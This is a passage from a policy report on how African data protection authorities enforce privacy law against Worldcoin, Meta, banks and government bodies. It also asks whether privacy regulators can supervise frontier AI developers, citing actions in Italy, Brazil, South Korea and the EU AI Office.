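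The prosecutor's decision to close the case nearly ended the suspension. The company then announced in June 2024 that it would resume operations in Kenya, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *High Court Declares Worldcoin’s Activities Illegal, Orders Biometric Data Deletion*.

Civil society groups led by the Katiba Institute won the case that settled the matter, *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), in the High Court of Kenya. Judge Aburili found that the Worldcoin companies had begun collecting data without valid registration and had not carried out the required impact assessment. She also found the consent invalid because the companies had tied it to a reward and explained too little, and because Orb operators had often installed the app and accepted its terms on people's behalf.

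The groups could not have obtained this ruling by complaining to the DPA, because Kenya's Act allows complaints only from the people whose data are at issue. Aburili let them go straight to court. The companies also objected that the groups had served the court papers on their agents in Kenya instead of abroad. She rejected this objection, partly because the companies had taken part in the case for a long time without protest. Other claimants could also serve foreign firms through their Kenyan agents.

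The court gave the companies seven days to delete the biometric data under the DPA's supervision, Michalsons reports. The DPA confirmed the deletion in a notice of 20 January 2026, according to Capital FM's *ODPC Confirms Deletion of Kenyans’ Biometric Data by Worldcoin* (2026). That was more than eight months after the judgment, although the companies may have deleted the data well before then.

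Kenya eventually stopped the scanning and got the data deleted, the most complete result in any African case involving AI or biometrics. The DPA handled the investigation and supervision, but it probably would not have got the data deleted without the Katiba Institute, since the requirements Kimondo lists from the DPA's enforcement notice mainly concerned better consent.

### Nigeria against Meta and MultiChoice

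Two Nigerian regulators penalised Meta in separate cases. The larger penalty came from the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission, which began investigating WhatsApp's new privacy policy in 2021. In July 2024 it fined Meta $220 million for violations that included sharing Nigerians' data without authorisation and using its market power to impose unfair privacy terms. A tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025.

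The country's DPA brought the other case after a Nigerian privacy group complained about Meta's behavioural advertising, which uses people's online activity to choose the adverts they see. In February 2025 the DPA fined Meta $32.8 million and issued eight corrective orders. Meta challenged the decision in the Federal High Court, and in October 2025 the two sides told the court that they had agreed to settle.

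Meta probably did not pay the DPA the full amount that year. The DPA's compliance revenue for 2025 was only about a tenth of the fine, though the DPA may have recorded a payment elsewhere or received one later. The settlement ended the DPA's case without a judgment on whether Meta's advertising was lawful.

In September 2026, a Lagos judge ruled in a private lawsuit that Meta could not rely on its contract with Facebook and Instagram users as the legal basis for profiling them, according to *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* (Rijo, 2026). The judge gave the company eight weeks to comply. The $100,000 is trivial for Meta, but the reasoning could matter a great deal to Nigerian lenders and other companies that use their terms of service to justify profiling.

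A woman in Delta State was less successful when she sued Meta for $25 million. *Court dismisses $25 million privacy suit against Meta in Delta* (Agbo, 2026) reports that the judge dismissed the case because she had not provided enough evidence that the company had violated her privacy or processed her data unlawfully. Individuals have few ways to find out what happens inside Meta's systems, but a DPA can demand documents, and publishing its findings could help private claimants.

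The consumer regulator's fine was almost seven times the DPA's, which supports the argument for sharing oversight. The consumer regulator is also moving further into AI. According to Tech Hive Advisory, its 2026 draft regulations would restrict profiling and automated decisions that exploit vulnerable consumers.

The DPA's case against MultiChoice, a South African pay-television group, was more conventional. In July 2025 it fined the company ₦766 million (about $500,000) for transferring data unlawfully and processing data intrusively. The violations affected both subscribers and non-subscribers, TechCabal reports. TechCabal does not report whether MultiChoice paid. The fine shows that the DPA will act against a big African company, but the case did not require it to understand an algorithm.

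### South Africa's fine on First National Bank

The Information Regulator fined First National Bank R1 million (about $59,000) in October 2026 after the bank's mobile app exposed the personal information of 88 home loan applicants to 696 unauthorised people. For nine of the applicants, this included account numbers. A customer discovered the fault and reported it to the regulator. *FNB issued with R1m fine for POPIA violation* (Mzekandaba, 2026) describes the findings.

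The Information Regulator found that the bank had responded poorly to repeated security incidents and had weak rules on how long to keep personal data. The bank's failure to protect the account numbers was an offence under POPIA, because it should have known of the risk and did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The regulator also issued an enforcement notice.

Tredger (2026) reports in *SA's data legislation advancing but gaps remain* that Sizwe Snail ka Mtuze, the former member who does not want the Information Regulator to oversee AI, nevertheless cited the fine as a sign that it was willing to use its enforcement powers. The fine is a tenth of the legal maximum and small for a major bank. In early December, it was still too recent to tell whether the bank would pay or contest it.

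The regulator examined how the bank had protected loan applicants' data, but not how it had decided who got a loan.

### The school results case

South Africa's Department of Basic Education publishes school-leaving results in newspapers, listing examination numbers without names. In November 2024 the Information Regulator ordered it to stop, to obtain consent for future publication and to redesign its numbering system. The department did not comply, and in December the regulator fined it R5 million.

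The regulator has lost every ruling in the dispute so far. In January 2025 a judge struck off the roll its urgent application to stop publication. In December 2025 a full bench of the High Court set aside the order and the fine, and told the regulator to pay the department's costs. *Information Regulator flunks matric results appeal* (Moyo, 2026) reports that the court refused the regulator leave to appeal on 3 June 2026, again with costs. The regulator has since applied directly to the Supreme Court of Appeal, according to Werksmans' *The regulator is watching* (2026).

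The main question was whether an examination number identifies a learner. The regulator argued that it could, because schools allocate the numbers in sequence and learners sit in that order, so they could work out a classmate's number. The judges found this speculative. Moonstone's *Matric results* quotes Judge Omphemetse Mooki's remark that "no empirical evidence supports the position". The regulator had evidently not tested its theory, for instance by asking some learners to find their classmates' results.

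This defeat could make it harder for the regulator to oversee AI. According to the digest by Michalsons, the court held that information is personal only if it allows identification "without more" and without unusual diligence. Companies often replace names with codes before they train a model on customer records. A developer could argue that coded records therefore fall outside POPIA, even though software can sometimes identify people by matching such records with other data. To counter this argument, a regulator would need a technical demonstration, which requires specialists that most African DPAs lack.

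### Fines that nobody collected

In late August 2026, the Information Regulator's officials went through the fines it had issued since its enforcement powers began in July 2021. *POPIA grace period limits regulator's fines* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports six of them.

| Organisation | Fine | Result by the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | R5 million | Not collected |
| Department of Basic Education | R5 million | Set aside; regulator seeking an appeal |
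| Blouberg municipality | R500,000 | Court reduced it to R250,000 |
| Electoral Commission | R100,000 | Paid |
| Lancet Laboratories | R100,000 | Paid |
| FT Rams Consulting | R100,000 | Still in process |

These fines add up to R10.8 million, and the regulator had definitely received only R200,000 of it, or less than 2 per cent.

The Blouberg case shows how a court may assess a fine. The municipality had put an employee's personal information on its website. It later removed the information but ignored both of the regulator's notices, so the regulator asked the High Court to confirm the fine. The judge halved it because the breach affected one person, the municipality had corrected it, and this was its first violation, according to a media statement by the Information Regulator (2026). An unfair credit-scoring model could affect thousands of people, so the first reason would not help a lender,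 though the other two might.

Pansy Tlakula, who chairs the Information Regulator, blames the grace period in POPIA. A public body that receives an enforcement notice usually complies before the deadline, and the regulator can then no longer fine it. Werksmans reports that the regulator is considering asking Parliament to allow immediate fines.

Tlakula's complaint is fair about deterrence, because an organisation can safely ignore the law until it receives a notice. But the law also achieves its purpose when a department repairs its security before the deadline. Unpaid fines therefore make the regulator look less effective than it is, and paying a fine does not prove that an organisation has changed anything.

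### Who the targets were and what started each case

The seven main cases sort as follows. The consumer regulator's case against Meta is not included because a DPA did not bring it.

| Case | Target | What started it | About an automated decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco, facial recognition | All users of the technology | The DPA's own concerns | No |
| Senegal, staff monitoring | One company | The company's application | No |
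| Kenya, Worldcoin | Foreign | The DPA's own review | No |
| Nigeria, Meta | Foreign | A privacy group's complaint | No, but about profiling |
| Nigeria, MultiChoice | Foreign | The DPA's own suspicions | No |
| South Africa, First National Bank | Local | A customer's report of a leak | No |
| South Africa, school results | Local, government | The DPA's own assessment | No |

The DPAs have been willing to confront foreign companies, and they opened four of the seven cases without a complaint. But none of the seven concerned an automated decision in the legal sense. Meta's advertising comes closest, because algorithms profile users and choose what to show them, but an advert rarely affects someone as seriously as a refused loan.

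Smaller cases mostly involve familiar privacy breaches. Kenya's DPA made more than 110 decisions in 2025, according to Tech Hive Advisory. Its targets around that time included a hospital and several schools. In 2023 it fined Roma School 4.55 million shillings ($35,000) for publishing pupils' pictures without parental consent. It has also found a microfinance bank liable for posting a former employee's picture on social media.

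People who recognise their own face in an advertisement can complain about it, but a trader who is refused credit because a badly designed model scored them too low sees only the refusal. A DPA that relies on complaints will therefore handle many cases about photographs and few about algorithms, even if algorithms do more harm.

The closest thing to an algorithm case came from a Nigerian court. Tech Hive Advisory reports that the court ordered a commercial bank to pay ₦2.3 million (about $1,500) for using a customer's data in automated loan recovery without adequate verification. Nigeria's DPA announced in early 2026 that it was investigating digital lenders, which may produce a stronger precedent, but it has not yet announced a result.

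### What courts did instead

In Kenya, judges have also handled AI cases without the DPA in the lead. In 2026, the High Court directed the government and health regulators to halt the activities of Rology's AI-assisted teleradiology platform, according to Gitonga, in *Court blocks Rology operations over health data compliance failures*. Someone has also petitioned a court over the telecoms company Safaricom's large-scale use of AI, alleging violations of privacy and equality.

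Courts can also award more money than the DPA can impose in a fine. In another case, the High Court ordered Safaricom to pay 11 subscribers 900,000 shillings ($6,900) each in damages for violating their privacy. The total of 9.9 million shillings is almost twice the DPA's maximum single fine of five million shillings.

Other Kenyan rulings have limited the DPA. One court held that the DPA may decide complaints and impose fines but may not rule on constitutional violations. In November 2026 the High Court set aside the DPA's award of 1.25 million shillings against Nutrihealth, a clinic, in a complaint about security cameras, because the clinic had not had a hearing. The judge added that the Data Protection Act gives the DPA no express power to decide damages, according to *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award* (Rijo, 2026).

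The DPA's order about the cameras stands, and the complaint returns to the DPA in January 2027. If other judges share this view of damages, a borrower treated unlawfully by a lender's software could still get an order from the DPA but would have to go to court for compensation, which few people would do over a loan of 5,000 shillings.

### Few published decisions

These are the cases that reached newspapers, law firms and courts, so they probably overstate how often DPAs confront powerful organisations. They also over-represent countries with active courts and a large technology press. Angola's DPA fined a technology company $505,000 and a digital centre $112,000 in mid-2026. Tech Hive Advisory does not name them and says only that they had failed to meet key data protection obligations. If nothing more has been published, other companies cannot learn from the fines what to do differently.

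Even South Africa's official record has gaps. The Information Regulator's *Enforcement Notices* page lists seven notices on personal data from May 2023 to May 2026, including one to WhatsApp in April 2025, but not Blouberg's. It dates the school results notice 20 November 2024, while the digest of the judgment gives 6 November. Werksmans says the regulator received more than 3,800 complaints in one year, far more than the seven notices listed, but the regulator may have settled or rejected many of those complaints without a formal notice.

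Press reports can add to the confusion by describing enforcement notices as fines. Mzekandaba's article on First National Bank lists the police service and the pharmacy chain Dis-Chem among organisations the regulator had fined. Both had received notices, but neither had received any of the fines officials described two months earlier.

Totals cannot replace published decisions. Nigeria's DPA publishes a yearly count of its investigations, but the count does not show how many involved software or what the organisations did afterwards. Some DPAs may have privately persuaded a lender to fix its scoring model. If so, their record on AI is better than it looks, but borrowers and other lenders cannot learn from it.

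## Can a privacy regulator supervise frontier AI developers?

African DPAs have confronted foreign technology companies over iris scans, advertising and data transfers. Authorities in Europe, Brazil and South Korea have also acted against companies that build general-purpose models. Several of these companies changed their products within weeks or months, but the regulators have had much less success with fines. Their orders dealt mostly with privacy notices, children and training data, and none addressed whether a model could help someone attack a computer network.

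### Italy and ChatGPT

OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's DPA, the Garante, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and the company took ChatGPT offline there. The service returned by the end of April. Within weeks OpenAI had introduced a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

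The Garante took much longer to impose a penalty. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It found that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a lawful basis, had not given people enough information, and had not reported the March 2023 breach. OpenAI appealed, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the decision.

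The court ruled on the Garante's jurisdiction and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company established in one EU country answers mainly to that country's DPA for its cross-border processing. Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings but almost nine months before the fine. The Garante had sent the continuing breaches to Ireland but argued that it could still punish those that had ended by then. The judge disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made a final decision.

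Lawyers disagree about what remains of the case. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) predicts that the Irish authority will take it over. In *Establish, Then Escape?*, Christakis and Monga (2026) doubt that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. If they are right, a developer could launch without an EU office and open one when a fine looked likely, and no authority could then punish it for the launch. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* lists no appeal or other step after the annulment.

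European DPAs can still act against AI companies that have no EU establishment. In July 2026 the Garante fined Character Technologies, the American company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, €158,000. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reports that the company had been late with its impact assessment and with appointing an EU representative, and had weak protections for minors.

No other European DPA had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch by March 2026, although several had opened investigations in 2023. Ireland's regulator got results from other AI developers through court action and talks. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order against X, which was using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. X settled by agreeing to stop the disputed processing permanently. Meta had paused its own training plans in June 2024 after talks with the regulator,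 and when it went ahead in May 2025 it had added clearer notices, an easier way to object and filters on the model's output, as Cross-Border Data Forum describes.

### Brazil and Meta's training data

Brazil's DPA, the ANPD, acted within a week when Meta changed its privacy policy to let it train its AI on users' public posts. The new policy took effect on 26 June 2024. On 2 July the ANPD ordered Meta to stop the training, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day it failed to comply, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*.

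The Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* sets out the ANPD's reasons. Meta relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis. Brazilian law does not allow companies to use sensitive data on that basis, and public posts can reveal someone's religion, politics or sexuality. People who had posted family photographs years earlier could not have expected Meta to train a model on them. Meta had notified Europeans of the change by email and in its apps, but Brazilians had to find it in Meta's privacy centre and then go through eight steps to reach the opt-out form. The policy did not explain how the training served the interests of children.

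Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider, but on 10 July the ANPD refused because the company had promised safeguards without giving a date for them. The ANPD lifted the order on 30 August after approving a compliance plan. Meta agreed to notify users at least 30 days before training began, to shorten the opt-out process and open it to people without accounts, and to replace identifying details with codes early in training. Meta still could not use the data of anyone under 18.

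The daily fine of about $9,100 can hardly have persuaded Meta, which took in that much revenue worldwide in less than two seconds in 2024. The size of the market probably mattered more, since Brazil had 102 million active Facebook users and was WhatsApp's second-largest customer base. NDTV reports that Meta suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil during the dispute, so each day of delay kept those tools out of a large market.

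The ANPD postponed a ruling on whether legitimate interest can ever justify AI training, and its August decision did not settle what should happen to any posts Meta had already used. The order affected how Meta collected data for future models but did not require it to change existing ones.

### DeepSeek and Clearview

OpenAI and Meta cooperated because they wanted to stay in Italy and Brazil. But when the Garante asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek about its chatbot in January 2025, the company at first replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, the ban was still in force in March 2026 and DeepSeek was effectively excluded from the Italian market.

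South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission won more concessions from the same company, DeepSeek. DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law and suspended new downloads of its app in February 2025 on the Commission's recommendation. The Commission then found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent. One transfer included text that people had typed into the chatbot. The Commission told DeepSeek to delete that text, and the app returned in late April with a revised privacy policy.

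Neither regulator restricted the model itself. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so an Italian company can download one and run it on its own computers. No prompts then go to China, which removes the Garante's main concern. But if the model could write malicious software, anyone in Italy with the right hardware could still use it for that.

A privacy regulator may be unable to collect a fine from a foreign company that ignores it, as the case of the American company Clearview AI shows. Clearview copied billions of photographs of faces from the web and sells police forces a search engine for them. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. There is no public sign that any of the four countries has collected its share of the total, almost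 €96 million, and Clearview has no European office or bank account for them to seize. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, saying that the company had ignored the EU authorities.

A company's local office helps regulators less than one might expect. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* quotes noyb's figure that Ireland had collected only 0.6 per cent of the billions in fines it had announced against American technology companies. Much of the rest was under appeal, so the figure mostly reflects slow courts. Clearview, by contrast, had not appealed in most of the countries that fined it.

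A DPA can still act against the foreign company's local customers. In 2021, Sweden's DPA fined the country's police for using Clearview, and the police could not claim to be outside its jurisdiction. An African DPA could likewise fine a bank that uses an unlawful foreign model. The bank would stop using the model, but the developer would lose only one customer.

### Does a trained model contain personal data?

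A DPA's power over a developer depends heavily on whether the finished model counts as personal data. A user can sometimes get a person's phone number or medical history out of a model by asking the right question, even though the weights contain no list of names and addresses.

Ireland's DPA asked the EDPB to settle how the GDPR applies to AI models. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could either extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model or obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The DPA judges each model separately and has to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

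The Opinion gives no number for "very unlikely". Suppose testers send a model a million prompts and get back the correct home addresses of 12 private individuals. That rate is low, but the model may answer a million prompts every hour, and a determined attacker would choose prompts that work better than average. A DPA would need its own specialists to decide whether the developer had tried hard enough to extract personal data in its tests.

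The Opinion then distinguishes three situations in which a developer trained a model unlawfully:

- The model still contains personal data and the developer uses it. The DPA decides case by case how far the unlawful training makes that use unlawful too.
- The model still contains personal data and another company uses it. That company should have checked where the training data came from and whether a court or DPA had found a violation.
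- The developer has made the model anonymous. If running it involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the unlawful training does not affect its later use.

Suppose a Kenyan bank downloads a foreign model and runs it on its own servers. If the weights contain personal data, the bank is processing that data even before it enters any customer details, and a regulator that followed the Opinion could ask what checks the bank had made on the developer. If the model is anonymous, Kenya's data protection office can examine only the information that goes into and comes out of it. The office would keep some power to ask the developer how it had collected Kenyans' data for training, provided Kenyan law applied to the collection.

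Scholars and lobbyists disagree about whether most models count as personal data. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that some language models are personal data in themselves, because they reproduce training data word for word or in a more general form. If so, people could demand to see, correct or erase what a model holds about them. ICLE, a law and economics think tank, argues that models are not stores of personal data. It points to developers' measures against memorisation, such as removing duplicates from the training text and filtering the model's output. Output filtering makes a leak less likely but leaves the memorised data in the weights, so filtering should count for less once anyone can download the model.

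Developers also dislike the uncertainty. Barczentewicz, in *The EDPB's AI Opinion Shows the Need for GDPR Enforcement Reform*, would prefer regulators to promise not to act against companies that meet clear conditions. The EDPB has since issued more detailed guidance, including draft guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026, which Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping and Blockchain* summarises. It also published *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) for consultation.

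If a DPA's authority over a model depends on whether the model contains personal data, a developer that carefully removes that data also puts the model outside the DPA's authority. This is sensible for privacy, but removing the data does not make the model any less capable of breaking into a computer.

### What supervising a frontier model requires

A supervisor of frontier models needs to do at least four things, and data protection law offers some help with each. The supervisor has to test models for dangerous capabilities, or check someone else's tests. It needs access to models before release, because nobody can recall weights once the developer has published them. It has to make sure that developers protect unpublished weights, since a thief could run a stolen model without its safeguards. It also needs to hear about serious incidents quickly.

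| Task | Nearest duty or power in data protection law | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Impact assessments and audits | Risks that do not come from using personal data |
| Get access before release | Advance filing of assessments in Kenya; authorisation of some uses in Senegal | Models released abroad, and any right to test the model itself |
| Protect the weights | The duty to keep personal data secure | Weights that contain no personal data |
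| Learn of serious incidents | The duty to report data breaches | Incidents that expose or destroy no personal data |

The Irish Data Protection Commission probably comes closest to having early access in practice. In its statement on Opinion 28/2024, it mentions working with companies that are developing new AI models, before the models launch in the EU. Such talks give a regulator some influence while the company can still change the product cheaply. But a privacy regulator uses them to discuss the lawful basis for training and the right to object, and it would need other staff to test the model for anything else.

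Offensive cyber capability, the ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and break into them, shows how large the gaps are in what a privacy regulator can supervise. A tester might build a practice network with invented staff and accounts, tell the model to take control of it, and record how far it gets. If the model found an unknown flaw in the software that controls electrical substations and used it to switch them off, the result would be very serious but would involve no personal data.

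The developer would have no duty under data protection law to tell a DPA about the test. Suppose it releases the model anyway, and criminals use it to shut down part of Ghana's electricity grid through a control system that holds no customer records. Ghana's DPA would still have no data breach to investigate. The country's Cyber Security Authority could help the power company recover, but it would have little leverage over a developer in California.

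A DPA could try to stretch its powers by arguing that an impact assessment must consider every way a model trained on personal data might harm people, including by hacking. The developer would reply that the danger comes from the model's skill with code and would be the same without any names in the training data. A court would probably agree with the developer, because the assessment concerns risks from processing personal data.

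### Why the EU gave these models to its AI Office

The EU already had a DPA in every member state when it wrote the AI Act, yet it left general-purpose models to the European Commission, which enforces the rules through its AI Office. According to the Act's preamble, this was to make the best use of expertise at EU level. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and 27 national authorities would have competed to hire them and then duplicated each other's tests. The ChatGPT case shows another advantage of central enforcement, since a developer cannot escape the AI Office by opening a subsidiary in another member state.

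Under the Act, the Office also enforces duties that data protection law does not impose. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate others. The developer of such a model must test it, including by simulated attack, and reduce any systemic risks it finds. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, which is $600 million for a developer with revenue of $20 billion.

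Even under this system, developers do not need approval before releasing a model. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold, which may happen during training.

The AI Office can draw on a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who can alert it to systemic risks and help national authorities on request. People from outside Europe may hold up to a fifth of the seats. The panel is meant to centralise expertise, as Marcelin notes, so a small country such as Malta can get advice from experts it could not afford to employ.

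The Office is less independent than a DPA. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* notes that it is part of the Commission's directorate for communications networks, content and technology and uses that directorate's staff. The EU evidently decided that concentrating expertise mattered more than keeping the supervisor independent of politicians. That choice is easier to defend for supervising private developers than for supervising police cameras, where the supervisor must oversee the state.

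An African country could write similar duties into its own law fairly easily. Enforcing them would be much harder, because the AI Office's ability to enforce its rules depends on the size of the EU market and on access to people who can run the tests.

### Who could do the testing

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) tries to count the published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. It finds fewer than 20 in ten years, and perhaps 10 to 15 on a strict definition, although Latin American governments alone had 234 documented algorithms. The United Kingdom had 524 firms selling AI assurance in 2024, with more than 12,500 employees.

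Researchers at Eticas found no fully published audit of a deployed system in sub-Saharan Africa. This adds to the doubts about TechCabal's report of an audit of ten African credit scorers, since such an audit would have been a landmark. Eticas itself carried out 13 lighter assessments in sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific region with the German development agency GIZ. The systems assessed included a landslide warning system in Rwanda and a tool for estimating coffee yields in Uganda.

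One of the Eticas audits shows what outside experts can find. A Latin American government used a model to score 3.9 million children for their risk of harm. Its developers reported 0.94 on a standard measure, which means that 94 per cent of the time, the model ranked a child who was later separated from their family above one who was not. But only about 3 children in 1,000 were separated. The system raised alerts for the 5 per cent of children with the highest scores, and this group included 73 per cent of those later separated. Among a million children, it would flag 50,000, including about 2,200 of the 3,000 who would later be separated. A social worker who knew only the 0.94 figure would trust the model far too much.

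The audit took place because an international funder wanted it and could get Eticas the data. The government received the report in 2020, but nobody published it. In India, Amnesty International could not complete an audit of a welfare system in Telangana because it was denied access. DPAs could help outside auditors, who often can analyse records but cannot obtain them. Many DPAs can compel an organisation to hand over records, even if they have nobody to analyse them.

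Galdon Clavell and Magaard attribute the shortage to a lack of money rather than ability, and argue that development banks and foundations should require independent audits of the AI they pay for. Eticas sells audits and would benefit from such a rule, but its evidence that audits happen when a funder insists is fairly convincing. It is less clear that money would quickly produce people who can test frontier models. Checking whether a hospital's software underestimates the risk to young women requires statistics and patient records, while testing whether a model can take over a power network requires security researchers, a realistic practice network and a lot of computing power.

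The two kinds of testing also compete for attention. The AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023 concentrate on frontier models, and Kenya and Singapore are the only Global South members of their international network. Galdon Clavell and Magaard complain that these institutes do not examine the systems already used to decide who gets welfare or farm credit. An African DPA with two technical specialists would probably prevent more harm by having them test a lender's system than by having them repeat a test that a well-funded institute has already run.

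### What leverage a country without developers has

Most African countries have no frontier developer to inspect or large data centre to shut down. allAfrica reports that Kenya's outgoing Data Commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, listed legal reforms on mutual assistance with other countries among her office's unfinished work. Mutual assistance could help the office gather evidence abroad, but it would not make an American developer dependent on Kenya.

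A regulator's most obvious way to put pressure on a developer is to threaten its access to the market, but this threat is weaker in smaller markets. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would lose 3 per cent of it by leaving Brazil if it earned $600 million there, but only 0.25 per cent by leaving Nigeria if it earned $50 million. A Nigerian order that required months of new safety testing might cost the developer more than the market was worth. Blocking the service would also hurt Nigerian companies that had built products on the model, and they would complain to their government long before the developer's shareholders noticed the loss.

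A country with a smaller market can obtain more by asking for things that take the developer little extra work. The ANPD's demands were effective partly because Meta had already designed notices for Europeans and could send similar ones to Brazilians. Similarly, Nigeria could ask for the safety reports and incident notices that a developer already prepares for the EU's AI Office. The developer would only have to send another copy, and refusing would be embarrassing. The Nigerian DPA could not compel a full report on cyber risks using only its power over personal data, so the country would need a new law or the developer's agreement to get one.

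Local users give a government leverage only if the developer cares about keeping them. A developer may value twenty million people who chat in Swahili or Hausa for more than their subscriptions, because their prompts, feedback and examples of languages that are rare on the web can improve its model. But the developer can collect some of that material without offering a service in the country, and a government that blocks the service harms its own citizens before it harms the developer.

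Procurement may be the most practical tool for a poor country. A health ministry that wants a chatbot for its clinics can write a contract that requires test results for the languages its patients speak, notice of serious incidents within three days, permission for an outside audit, and a local representative who can receive legal papers. The ministry does not have to prove that its country's data protection law applies to a company in California. If the supplier breaks the contract, the ministry can withhold the next payment, so it avoids the trouble European regulators have had collecting fines from Clearview.

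The DPA could draft standard clauses for all ministries and check whether suppliers follow them. Donors who pay for a project could insist on the same terms. However, a ministry may want the chatbot too much to enforce its contract, and it will often buy from a local reseller that has no influence over the developer. The contract also covers only the product the ministry buys, so it does not apply to a criminal who uses the same model through a private account or, if the developer has published the weights, runs it without an account.

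## Can regional and international networks coordinate AI oversight?

A frontier developer has little reason to cooperate with a single African country, but it might cooperate with ten acting together. If the developer with $20 billion in revenue earned $200 million across ten African countries, leaving all of them would cost it 1 per cent of that revenue, four times as much as leaving Nigeria alone but only a third as much as leaving Brazil. Cooperation could help more with the shortage of experts, because ten DPAs could share one team that knows how to test a model. African DPAs already use several networks to exchange information, train staff and publish joint statements, but no network can give a company an order.

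### The African network

African DPAs founded the Network of African Data Protection Authorities (NADPA-RAPDP, from its English and French initials) in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, in September 2016. According to NADPA-RAPDP (2023), it has a General Assembly, an elected Board and a Permanent Secretariat, which Morocco's DPA runs from Rabat. The network works in English, French and Portuguese.

NADPA-RAPDP had 21 members and three observers in May 2023. Tech Hive Advisory reports that the network admitted Malawi, Guinea, Togo and Madagascar in May 2026, which would make 25 members if no others had joined or left. The figure of "over 30" on the Nigerian DPA's website includes observers still waiting for admission. Some members also have other responsibilities. Côte d'Ivoire and Eswatini are represented by their telecommunications regulators, and Chad by its information security agency. A DPA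 investigating police surveillance might hesitate to share its files with an agency like Chad's.

The General Assembly elects the Board, admits members, approves activity reports and adopts declarations. The network's main stated aim is to provide a platform for exchange and cooperation. Only the national authorities have powers over companies, so the network cannot fine a developer or overrule a member that prefers not to act. It does not appear to publish a budget. In May 2026 Immaculate Kassait, then Kenya's Data Commissioner and the network's outgoing vice chair, asked members for "stronger collaboration on enforcement" and continued support of the secretariat, according to ODPC's *NADPA AGM Conference in Côte d'Ivoire* (2026).

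Niger's case shows how little protection membership gives a DPA. In 2023 the members elected Niger's DPA to the network's presidency and planned to hold the 2026 assembly in Niger. They met in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire, instead, with Niger attending. Within three weeks, Niger's government had abolished the DPA by decree.

### The Abidjan Declaration

On 19 May 2026, the authorities at the Abidjan meeting adopted a declaration and a roadmap for 2026–2030. APAnews (2026) and Financial Afrik's *La gouvernance des données personnelles au cœur de l'économie numérique africaine* (2026) report that 24 delegations attended the conference. *Nigeria Leads the Charge* (2026), from the Nigerian DPA (NDPC), names 21 African countries at the network's general meeting, held the same week. Both figures may be right if three delegations attended only the conference.

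APAnews reports that the regulators acknowledged in the declaration a persistent lack of money, technical capacity and independence. This admission is useful evidence, since regulators have few reasons to exaggerate their own lack of independence. They also agreed that older laws do not adequately cover the vulnerabilities that AI, biometrics, digital finance and global platforms have created, and that uncoordinated national laws weaken Africa's voice abroad.

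The authorities urged governments to build data protection into their national AI and cybersecurity strategies. They also want organisations to move from "symbolic" to "demonstrable" compliance. A lender, for example, would have to keep an up-to-date record of how it uses personal data, carry out formal risk assessments and appoint a trained data protection officer, rather than just post a privacy policy online. Such records would help a DPA find out which lenders use scoring models.

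A declaration by regulators cannot create a legal duty, although APAnews writes that organisations will be "legally required" to provide this evidence. Kenya's and Nigeria's acts already require impact assessments for risky processing. Where a country's law does not require them, its parliament would have to amend the law.

The declaration also recommends a unified African doctrine on enforcement, though APAnews does not report what the doctrine would contain. If the members agreed, for instance, that a credit score is personal data even when a bureau calculated it, a lender working in eight countries could expect the same rule in each. Financial Afrik's *L'Afrique veut faire de la gouvernance des données un levier de souveraineté* (2026) describes more concrete promises by the host regulator, which said it would modernise its handling of complaints and work with other African authorities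 to deepen its expertise in emerging technology.

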